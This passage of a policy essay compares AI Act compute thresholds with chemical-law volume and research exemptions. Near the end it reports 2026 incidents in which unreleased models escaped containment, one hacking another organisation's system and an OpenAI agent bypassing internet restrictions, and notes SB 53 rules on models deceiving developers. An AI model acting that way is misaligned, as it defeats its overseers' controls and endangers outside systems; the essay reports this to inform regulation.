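| 50-fold | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10^19 FLOP |

At Epoch AI's best guess, the matching model would need a thousandth of the compute set as the EU's systemic-risk threshold. That is also below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the model would need only an eighth of the systemic-risk threshold.

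The middle and lower rows probably overstate the fall, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency rose about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade for training runs near the frontier, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Most of the gains came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture that language models now use, and its advantage grows with scale. A developer trying to reproduce a 10^25 FLOP model with 10^22 FLOP would therefore lose part of the benefit. The study also extrapolated these estimates from small experiments up to 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI itself finds it hard to explain a tenfold gain every year, because that would imply a millionfold improvement in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not very different.

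Mertens and colleagues give an example of how far the training compute needed for modest abilities has fallen. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing, was trained with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the end of their sample, an Nvidia model scored slightly higher with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much.

Heim and Koessler reply that algorithmic progress is gradual, so regulators can adjust the threshold as it happens. They also note that this progress doesn't help a developer deliberately evade the law, because a developer that already uses the best methods still loses capability if it cuts its compute. Both points are reasonable, but in making the first they concede that the number has no lasting meaning. Better methods are a smaller problem for ranking models, since the developers of the largest models can use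 them too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, that growth alone adds 0.27 units of capability a year, while they attribute about 0.30 to better methods and data, so a regulator can't ignore either.

### Training after pre-training

Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of the compute in a typical training run. (Google DeepMind develops large models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.) Developers have since put much more work into post-training, which follows pre-training. In reasoning training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the procedure reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to work through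 a problem at length before it answers.

Compute spent this way can add far more capability than the same amount spent on pre-training. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which it believes was built from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics, though part of the gain came from giving o1 more computing time to answer.

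o1 scores 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. If capability rose with pre-training compute at the average rate, a developer would need about 20 times the compute to gain that much. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about ten times the compute. By either estimate, a model could match or exceed the capability of a 10^25 FLOP model while using well under 10^25 FLOP.

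DeepSeek seems to have done this when it trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, by adding reasoning training to V3. That training used about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute and raised the score on a difficult mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Based on the rough figure above for V3, R1-Zero's total training compute would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but the presumption wouldn't apply.

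OpenAI's flagship models also broke the pattern. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 despite taking less compute to train. In September 2025, Epoch AI attributed the lower compute to a focus on post-training a smaller model. Achieving the same gain through more pre-training alone would have taken between 16 and 110 times GPT-4.5's compute, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate the slope.

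In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve models incrementally, but not enough to catch up with models pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. They cited post-training gains equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. Judging by GPT-5, they seem to have underestimated post-training, though some of GPT-5's advantage may come from better pre-training.

If most training compute eventually goes into reasoning training, a law that counts both pre-training and post-training could again use total compute to rank models by capability fairly well. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training.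 But the relationship between total compute and capability would have changed, so a threshold chosen when nearly all compute went into pre-training would no longer correspond to the same level of capability.

### Running a model for longer

A user can improve a model's answers without using any more training compute. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and let the user or another program pick the best. If a model solves a programming problem 30% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 97% of the time, and a checker that recognizes correct solutions can then pick it out.

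*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more inference compute could let a model below a threshold match one above it. A threshold that also counted inference compute would depend on how people use the model, which the developer can't fully know during training. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on a test when it could use tools. They also cite Claude Code, which improves the programming ability of Anthropic's models by connecting them to software and databases.

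These gains have limits. Ten attempts help much less if the model makes the same mistake each time, or if nobody can tell which answer is right. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that performance often levels off, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might not make good use of most of it. Getting past such a plateau takes considerable research. A user can also run a larger model for longer, and Heim and Koessler cite evidence that some enhancements work better on larger models. Longer running may therefore leave the ranking of models much the same when everyone has a similar budget. That is less reassuring to a regulator if an attacker is willing to spend heavily on a model that ordinary customers run cheaply.

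### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher's outputs usually provide more guidance than ordinary text, so the student needs far less compute than a model trained from scratch. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's measured capability and used about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, the student of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Modern language models may not compress as well, but Meta did distil its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one.

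Distillation requires a teacher model that somebody has already trained. Epoch AI notes that it makes existing capabilities cheaper without giving developers access to higher ones. A compute threshold can therefore still catch the first model to reach a dangerous level. This gives a regulator time to examine that model, but the time may be short. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone could download from January to May 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. That lag reflects gains from every method, not just distillation.

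### Hooker's objection, two years on

Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker also argued that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker gave too little weight to the thresholds' limited role as a first filter.

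Some of Hooker's evidence was weaker than it looked because it compared models by number of parameters, not training compute. A small model can use more training compute than a large one, so these comparisons don't directly test a compute threshold. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and these models overtook many larger ones. In one of Hooker's examples, Aya 23 8B easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

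Executive Order 14110 set a separate compute threshold for biological models, which a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded sixfold. Hooker saw no sign that models near or above this threshold were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler were also unsure about the threshold, since evidence for scaling laws in biology is thin and data quality seems to matter more.

Later events have supported Hooker's criticism of a fixed threshold. Reasoning models arrived within months, and DeepSeek and OpenAI both showed that a model could outperform a rival or predecessor while using less compute. Hooker also objected that the thresholds applied to almost no existing models, but this is no longer true of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above that level by the end of 2028.

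Hooker was less right about prediction. Researchers had often derived scaling laws from fewer than 100 models, but Mertens and colleagues used 809 and still found a clear relationship between compute and test performance. GPT-4.5 also performed close to the level predicted from the Llama 3 trend. But these results are for general tests. Hooker reported that performance on code generation had followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other abilities scaled erratically. A regulator worried about a particular ability would need evidence of how that ability scales with compute before treating any amount of compute as a warning sign.

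Hooker proposed that regulators focus on the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures, which could include compute. Such a rule would use compute only to compare models from the same year, which the evidence supports better than comparing models across years.

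## Two proxies for two different parts of risk

Production volume is a rough guide to exposure, while training compute is a rough guide to capability, which is closer to hazard. REACH requires a 90-day toxicity study when a company's output of a substance passes 100 tonnes a year, because many people may come into contact with the substance, although the tonnage is no evidence that it is toxic. The EU's AI Act requires tests for dangerous abilities when a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, because such a model probably has more of them. The developer must run the same tests however many people use the model.

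REACH and the AI Act both lead to tests of hazard, but they use proxies for different parts of risk to decide when those tests are required. Under REACH, the trigger is production volume, a rough proxy for exposure. Above 10 tonnes, a company generally has to consider hazard and exposure together. The AI Act uses training compute, a rough proxy for hazard, to decide when a provider must investigate a model's hazards more closely. The number of people who use the model matters mainly afterwards, when the provider assesses its risks.

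Low exposure can also spare a chemical company a full notice through LoREX, but the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has no comparable route.

Safety training can make one of two equally capable models less dangerous, so capability isn't quite the same as hazard. Compute also partly indicates exposure, since people tend to use more capable models more widely. But a developer can reserve a very capable model for a few customers, or give a weak one to everyone. The few published comparisons of chemical and AI rules don't separate hazard and exposure in this way, so the distinction is an inference from how the laws work.

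### Counting users and counting use

The closest AI counterpart of production volume is the scale of a model's use, which has a small role in the AI Act. The act's definition of systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market, because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm. According to a recital, thresholds could also take into account how many users a model may affect, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold does not.

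Annex XIII does include user numbers among the criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex also lists the number of registered end users, but gives no figure.

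A model that passes 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria for systemic risk, but before designating it, the Commission must still find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler point out that the act doesn't make clear what "equivalent" means here. Wide use might count as impact. But the definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities, so the Commission could find it hard to designate a popular model that is only moderately capable.

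The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms and search engines, uses user numbers much more directly. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the risks it creates, such as those to elections, public security and users' mental health. ChatGPT came under these rules as a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen justifies the closer scrutiny by the services' "large impact on our citizens and society". The tonnage bands in REACH follow similar reasoning, since wide exposure is enough to require a company to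 investigate possible harm.

Even this threshold covers only part of what people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, because not every conversation involves a web search. The Commission hasn't designated the chat function separately, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including it in the risk assessment as a system related to search. The threshold also applies to services, not models. If hundreds of small apps use the same model, the model could reach 45 million people without any one app meeting the threshold.

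A user count measures how many people come into contact with an AI model, whereas production volume measures only how much of a substance there is. But a user count doesn't measure how much contact each person has, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as someone who talks to it for five hours a day.

Inference compute is closer to a measure of total use. A dense model with 405 billion parameters, like the largest Llama 3.1 model, performs about 8.1 × 10^11 operations for each token it processes. If 100 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, inference compute would equal the model's training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. But a model with a hundredth as many parameters could process the same number of tokens with a hundredth of the compute. Inference compute also rises when a model reasons for longer, which can make it more capable, so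 it reflects hazard as well as exposure.

Developers can't always measure how much their models are used either. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers may lack this information for open models, which people can download and run elsewhere. A chemical company knows how much it has made, even if it doesn't know where all of it went.

### Early signs of hazard

The closest chemical counterpart of training compute is an early sign that a substance may be toxic. REACH uses such signs in the 1–10 tonne band, where a predicted hazard can require the maker of an older substance to run the full set of Annex VII tests. The predictions may come from what reachonline.eu's *Annex III* calls (Q)SARs, computer models that estimate toxicity from a molecule's structure. Like estimates of training compute, these predictions are available early, can be wrong, and mainly prompt further tests.

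The European Chemicals Agency has an inventory of substances that show such signs. HSENI, the workplace safety regulator in Northern Ireland, describes it as essentially a list of potentially hazardous substances, because it doesn't cover how people use them. The company has to add that information itself.

A prediction based on a chemical's structure can point to a particular hazard, such as cancer, whereas training compute suggests only a model's general level of ability. Some criteria in AI law are more specific. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and according to a European Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it.

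The exclusion of PFAS from the low volume exemption is more like a compute threshold than any tonnage rule is, because the exclusion depends on a feature of the substance that the company knows before it starts production.

### Four cases

Risk can be high because of hazard or because of exposure. Four imaginary products show what each threshold catches. A potent substance causes cancer at low doses, and its maker produces 500 kilograms a year. A mild substance slightly irritates the skin of a few people, and its maker sells 5,000 tonnes a year for use in household cleaning products. A highly capable model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is good at attacking computer networks and has 500 users. A modest model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, helps 200 million people a day write messages on their phones.

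| Product | Hazard | Exposure | Result under the volume or compute threshold | Other rules that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potent substance, 500 kg a year | High | Low | No REACH registration; can apply for the US low volume exemption | EPA can refuse the exemption; the EU can restrict the substance if it learns of the danger |
| Mild substance, 5,000 tonnes a year | Low | High | Data requirements of all four REACH bands; full US notice | EPA can require tests if releases or human exposure are large enough |
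| Capable model, 500 users | High | Low, counting only users | Above the compute thresholds in the EU, California and South Korea | Revenue adds duties in California; South Korea applies further criteria |
| Modest model, 200 million users | Low | High | Only the EU's ordinary duties for general-purpose models | Possible EU designation; the DSA, if the service is a large enough platform or search engine |

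REACH registration misses potent substances made in small volumes, just as compute thresholds miss risky models trained with modest compute. The American system is more likely to catch these substances because EPA reviews them before production, though it may not recognize the hazard.

A production-volume threshold can trigger testing of a mild substance, so crossing it doesn't show that a product is dangerous. The tests may find nothing serious, but they may still be worth the expense, since even a rare allergy would affect many people if such a widely sold product caused it.

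Small risks add up in the same way for the modest model. If it gives dangerously bad advice once in a million uses, and 200 million people each use it once a day, it will give 200 dangerous answers a day. Heim and Koessler would leave many such problems to rules about particular applications, which apply regardless of training compute. The AI Act has such rules for uses like hiring and education. Such rules seem less suited to an assistant that people use for all kinds of tasks.

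The number of users is a poor measure of exposure for the capable model. A chemical harms people who come into contact with it, but the victims of a cyberattack need never have used the model that helped the attacker. One malicious customer out of 500 could harm millions of people. Heim and Koessler say that user numbers correlate with risks from accidents and, to some extent, misuse. User numbers may not correlate with the risk that somebody steals the model before release, or that the model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. An exemption for models with few users, like the low volume exemption for chemicals, would exempt the capable model, even though it is the kind of model that compute thresholds are meant to catch.

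Chemical law faces a similar problem with explosives. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the EU's rules for chemicals that people can turn into bombs, such as ammonium nitrate. Suppliers must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions, including unusually large purchases. The rules depend on the substance and the buyer rather than on tonnage bands, and they use quantity as a sign of what the buyer might intend.

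### Copying a trained model

A yearly limit on mass restricts total contact with a substance, because making another ten tonnes takes about as much raw material as making the first ten. Training compute has no such connection with use, because a developer trains a model once and can then copy it without training it again. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under two hours.

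A small-quantity exemption would therefore lose an important safeguard if lawmakers applied it to training compute. The 10,000-kilogram limit restricts how much of a substance reaches people even if EPA wrongly concludes that the substance is harmless, whereas a compute limit does nothing to restrict the spread of a model that a regulator wrongly assumes is harmless. A regulator could plausibly make that mistake because better methods keep raising what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Exempting low-compute models can still make sense, but only because of their limited capability or the cost of regulating them, not because people will have little contact with them.

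Mistakes are also hard to reverse once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can recall every copy. In this way, a published model resembles a chemical that never breaks down. The model can also become more hazardous after release. Williams and colleagues warn that people who modify somebody else's model may improve its capabilities or compromise its safety features. They note that a small amount of further training can be enough to remove safeguards.

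However, running a model also takes hardware, which governments could try to limit. Heim and Koessler note that the threshold for computing clusters in Executive Order 14110 applied to infrastructure that can run models as well as train them. That threshold, 10^20 operations a second, corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their maximum speed. A government that controlled access to clusters of this size could limit how many people use a very large model, much as a tonnage limit restricts contact with a substance. Heim and Koessler also support thresholds that identify large providers of computing power, which would then have to check who their customers are, much as sellers of explosive chemicals must.

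Hardware limits would restrict mass use much better than they would restrict one dangerous user. The largest Llama 3.1 model fits in the memory of eleven 80-gigabyte H100s, though training it took Meta the equivalent of about 320 years on eleven such chips. The 3.8-billion-parameter model among the Commission's examples takes up less than 8 gigabytes, so it can fit on a good laptop. Models below a compute threshold tend to be smaller than those above it, so hardware limits would be weakest for the models that a small-quantity exemption would cover.

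A closer equivalent of the low volume exemption would cap inference compute. A provider that runs its model only on its own servers could accept a yearly limit on use and apply to the regulator before exceeding it. This would keep average exposure low as long as nobody stole the model. But an attacker might need only a few thousand tokens, and any reasonable cap would allow that many.

### Measuring exposure or capability directly

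In chemical law, the direct alternative to a limit on volume is a limit on exposure, as in LoREX. A company can accept the limit before it makes the substance, because it designs the process, chooses the protective equipment and picks its customers. Much of the cost comes from finding out how those customers will use the substance and making sure they keep to the conditions. Regulators can check actual exposure only later, for instance by sampling the air in a factory.

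For AI models, the direct alternative to measuring compute is testing capabilities, which requires a model to test. A developer can decide in advance who may use its model but not precisely what the model will be able to do, and Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts still highly unreliable. Testers can examine the finished model only after the developer has paid to train it. Toxicologists, in contrast, can start testing with a small sample of a chemical before the company builds a factory.

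Heim and Koessler give a provisional ranking of the measures that regulators might use for AI:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Before training |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | After training, before release |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | Sometimes before release, otherwise after |
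| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Before training |

The ratings are judgments by two supporters of compute thresholds, but they show a trade-off, because the measure that correlates best with risk is also the hardest to obtain. Timing limits what a law can require. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that they apply.

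Some industries set limits on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine decisions in this way, so they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. They also warn that a limit on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

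Regulators need a proxy more for AI models than for new chemicals. Before training, nobody can reliably measure what a model will be able to do, whereas EPA learns a new chemical's intended uses along with its planned volume. After training, the case for relying on compute is much weaker, because testers can examine models on either side of the threshold.

### Who can afford the duties

Both proxies also favour small producers, who may be unable to afford the duties. Botham and colleagues call it an economic reality that low-tonnage products are unlikely to bear the cost of extensive testing. The REACH preamble (EUR-Lex, 2015) calls for special attention to the regulation's effects on small and medium-sized enterprises. Heim and Koessler make the same argument for compute, since a developer that can pay for a very large training run can presumably pay for evaluations too.

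Tonnage is a poor guide to what a company can pay. A company that sells five tonnes of a specialist chemical at €1,000 a kilogram earns €5 million. A company that sells 500 tonnes of another chemical at €1 a kilogram earns €500,000 but has to meet the much heavier data requirements of the 100-tonne band. A large multinational that makes many substances in small amounts can also benefit from the lighter duties for each.

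A regulator can infer more about spending from compute, because training at a given scale has a fairly predictable cost. Compute will become less useful for this purpose as prices fall. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $7 million in 2031.

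Lawmakers could consider a company's size directly, as California does with revenue. Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on conventional measures of size, such as the number of employees. A major AI developer can have a relatively small staff, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Revenue avoids only part of this problem, since a new company can train a very capable model before it earns much.

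Affordability is the argument for volume exemptions that applies most easily to AI, because it doesn't depend on how well quantity indicates risk. But it doesn't improve safety, since an employer's inability to afford a cancer study does nothing to protect the workers who handle the potent substance.

### Earlier comparisons of chemical and AI rules

Governments could make tests cheaper instead of excusing small producers from them. REACH encourages companies that register the same substance to share data and costs, partly to avoid repeating tests on animals. In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds (2020) suggests a similar system for particular AI applications, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. Developers would register their systems, test them by agreed methods, and share data and the cost of collecting it. Dodds presents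 this as a thought experiment and doesn't discuss tonnage bands.

Cost sharing would probably save less money in AI than in chemicals. Companies that make the same substance can share one toxicity study, but two developers' models usually differ, so each model needs its own tests. The developers could still share the questions and the equipment.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) cite REACH registration above one tonne a year as a precedent for national registries of AI models, along with US registries for drugs and nuclear materials. They would set the threshold above the models of 2024 but low enough to include the next generation. REACH's threshold is much lower relative to its market, and thousands of ordinary substances exceed it. REACH is therefore a better precedent for having a registry than for setting the threshold near the frontier. Their summary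 lists compute, the number of parameters and test results among the information that developers should register, but not the number of users.

Williams and colleagues take a different lesson from chemical law. They suggest that model providers might vet customers who want to modify a model significantly, as suppliers vet the buyers of explosive chemicals. They also draw on food additive rules, which require manufacturers to tell food producers how to use additives within safe limits. These proposals concern what happens after a product leaves its maker, which neither production volume nor training compute measures.

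Bommasani and colleagues come closest to comparing quantities. They group training compute with a Clean Air Act rule that requires permits for facilities able to emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 250 tons outside certain categories such as chemical plants. But emissions are closer to exposure than production volume is, and much closer than compute, because they measure what enters the air. A factory can reduce its emissions with better filters without producing less. Bommasani and colleagues compare tests of a model's abilities to the US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. That limit restricts the hazard in each product, however many the company sells.

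## Exemptions for research

Someone has to make a new substance before anyone can test its toxicity. A law that required the test results first would prevent the tests, so TSCA and REACH both exempt research from most of their duties on new chemicals. These exemptions depend partly on small quantities, but also on who handles the substance and where it can go. The EU's AI Act also excludes research, with far fewer conditions, even though the largest AI experiments are also the training runs that compute thresholds are meant to cover.

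### Research under TSCA

Section 5(h)(3) of TSCA, in the text published by govinfo, exempts companies from notifying EPA if they make a substance "only in small quantities" for scientific experiments, analysis or chemical research, including research to develop a product. Congress left EPA to define "small quantities". EPA's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, treats a quantity as small if it is no greater than the research reasonably requires, and sets no limit in kilograms. EPA explained in the Federal Register (1986) that no single limit would suit the variety of research in the chemical industry, and everyone who commented on this agreed.

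Under its early rules for the inventory of existing chemicals, EPA had presumed that a company making less than 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms) of a substance a year was doing research.

While developing its additive, the gear-oil company might make 20 kilograms in a laboratory and then 12,000 kilograms in a pilot plant, a small factory for testing the production process. Both batches count as research if the trials need that much, even though the second exceeds the low volume exemption's limit. The company doesn't have to apply to EPA, but it bears the entire burden of proving that it qualifies, according to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*.

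The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) sets conditions instead of a fixed limit. A "technically qualified individual" must use the substance or directly supervise those who do. This person must be able to understand its risks and is responsible for safe methods and safety assessments. The company doesn't have to run new tests, but it must review what it already knows about the substance, including test data, warnings from suppliers and any bad reactions among people exposed to it. It must then warn its researchers, and any outside researchers it supplies, of health risks that it has reason to suspect.

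In a laboratory, where one person can easily handle the containers, the company can skip the review if it follows prudent practices for substances of unknown toxicity. EPA refused to extend this to pilot plants, because they use relatively large quantities and their workers may have less protection. A company that makes more than 100 kilograms a year for research must also record how much it made and what happened to it.

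The company can sell the additive to other researchers but not to consumers, and generally can't use it for any other commercial purpose without first notifying EPA. An exception for finished articles weakens this control. EPA gives the example of a car painted with a coating that contains an experimental pigment. A company that produced the car in the course of genuine research can sell it without notifying EPA, but can't sell the paint itself. Drivers are not trained researchers, though they probably have less contact with a dry coating than painters have with liquid paint.

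### Two research exemptions under REACH

REACH has one exemption for scientific research and another for developing products and processes. The European Chemicals Agency explains both in its *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017). Scientific research means experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, with less than one tonne of the substance a year. The limit applies to the company that makes or imports the substance, so ten laboratories in one company would together exceed it if each used 150 kilograms a year.

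Even without the exemption, no company has to register a substance below one tonne. The exemption matters because it lets researchers work with substances that the EU has restricted or that other users need authorisation to use. "Controlled conditions" means measures to control exposure, or to minimise it if the hazards are unknown. ECHA's examples include limiting access to qualified people and collecting the waste.

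The 12,000 kilograms from the pilot plant would come under the second exemption, for "product and process orientated research and development" (PPORD). This exemption has no fixed quantity limit, but the company must notify ECHA and pay a fee. Under Article 9 of REACH, reproduced in *Exemption from the general obligation to register* (2016), the notification must include the identities of the company and the substance, any hazard classification, the estimated quantity, and the names of the customers who will take part in the research. The company can start two weeks after notifying ECHA unless ECHA objects.

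The exemption lasts five years. ECHA can extend it by up to five more if the research programme justifies this, or by up to ten for substances used only to develop medicines or never placed on the market. ECHA can also impose conditions to ensure that only staff of the listed customers handle the substance, that the company collects any leftovers, and that the public never receives the substance, even inside an article. The car with the experimental pigment, for example, could not go on sale under this exemption. One condition might be regular reports on how much of the substance the company has made, used, lost and thrown away.

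Research quantities don't count towards the tonnage that a company has to register. In ECHA's example, a company makes 11 tonnes a year, of which two are for PPORD, so it registers only nine. That keeps it below 10 tonnes, where heavier duties start. PPORD is stricter than the exemption for scientific research in that EU restrictions and authorisation requirements apply to it unless they specify otherwise.

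Both laws allow researchers to use a substance without knowing its hazards because exposure is expected to be low. Researchers usually need little of the substance, they are trained to handle it, and they keep it until the work is finished. If a pilot plant needs several tonnes, the laws make up for the larger quantity by requiring records, warnings to workers or a list of named customers.

### Research exclusions in the AI Act

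The AI Act also distinguishes scientific research from product development. Article 2, as published by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, excludes AI systems and models built and put into service only for scientific research. It separately excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms that the second exclusion covers work on products, and justifies the exclusions by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The European Commission also describes prototyping before release as outside the act.

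The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy of the act published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. This limit resembles the rule that keeps research chemicals away from consumers. But neither exclusion depends on the amount of compute, the staff's training or the model's security.

| Exemption | Limit on quantity | Filing | Who may handle the product | What ends the exemption |
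|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA research | What the research reasonably requires | None | People under a technically qualified individual | Most other commercial uses |
| REACH scientific research | Less than 1 tonne a year per company | None | Anyone working under controlled conditions | Reaching 1 tonne or leaving controlled conditions |
| REACH PPORD | What the research requires | Notification and fee | Staff of the company and its listed customers | Five years, unless ECHA extends it |
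| AI Act, scientific research | None | None | No rule | Use for another purpose |
| AI Act, work before release | None | None under the exclusion itself | No rule | Release, putting into service or real-world testing |

The exclusion for work before release is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's compute threshold. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training begins, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's lifecycle starts with its main pre-training run. But the act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the market, so a company that trained a very capable model and kept it in-house could argue that it wasn't a provider.

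### Models that only the developer uses

A developer may use a model every day without releasing it, which is hard to describe as research alone. Under the AI Act, supplying an AI system for the developer's own use can count as putting it into service, so internal use could bring the system within the act unless its sole purpose is scientific research. A recital suggests that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that affect nobody outside the company, but should always apply to models with systemic risk. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

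TSCA separates research from commercial use more clearly. If the gear-oil company started using its experimental additive in the machines that make its ordinary products, that would be a commercial use, and the research exemption would end. A developer does much the same thing when its engineers use an unreleased model to write commercial software.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use and has no research exclusions like the EU's. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

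SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An unreleased model could therefore break out of its test environment without the developer having to report it.

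Before it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 also covered models at this stage, because it required companies to report ongoing or planned training.

### When the experiment is the largest training run

The purpose of chemical research usually limits its scale. A toxicologist needs a small sample, and a company that needs tonnes is testing a production process or preparing to sell something. AI researchers often want to know what happens at a larger scale. To find out how a model behaves after 10^27 training operations, a developer has to perform that many. If an AI law copied EPA's definition of small quantities, it would exempt even the largest training run as long as the research reasonably required it.

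Limiting the number of copies doesn't make an AI model less capable. An unreleased model can have all the abilities of the version customers will use. A research exemption for such models would therefore have to rely on trained staff and controlled access, and several incidents in 2026 suggest that these safeguards can fail.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. In August, Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked another organisation's system. According to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), the model got onto the internet because an independent testing company had set up its systems incorrectly. Sending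 a model to outside testers is much like sending a chemical sample to another laboratory. TSCA would require the sender of the sample to give written notice that it was only for research and to warn of any health risks the sender had reason to suspect.

On September 20, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was the second such pause in two months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that security improvements after an earlier incident were not enough. The pause ended on October 1.

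In its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A research exemption for contained models would depend on similar assumptions. Chemical containment can fail too, but a broken flask can't release more than it holds. A model that reaches the internet can affect distant computers, and the size of the experiment doesn't limit how many.

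Nobody has published a count of the training runs in which containment held, so these incidents don't show how often it fails. They do show the value of research before release, because OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-task model before customers had it. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By then, OpenAI had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. If OpenAI is right, an exclusion that ignores scale is hardest to defend for the most capable models.

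### Protecting small-scale research

Most academic research needs no such precautions. Few university groups could pay the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the thresholds for the most capable models would not apply to them even without a research exclusion.

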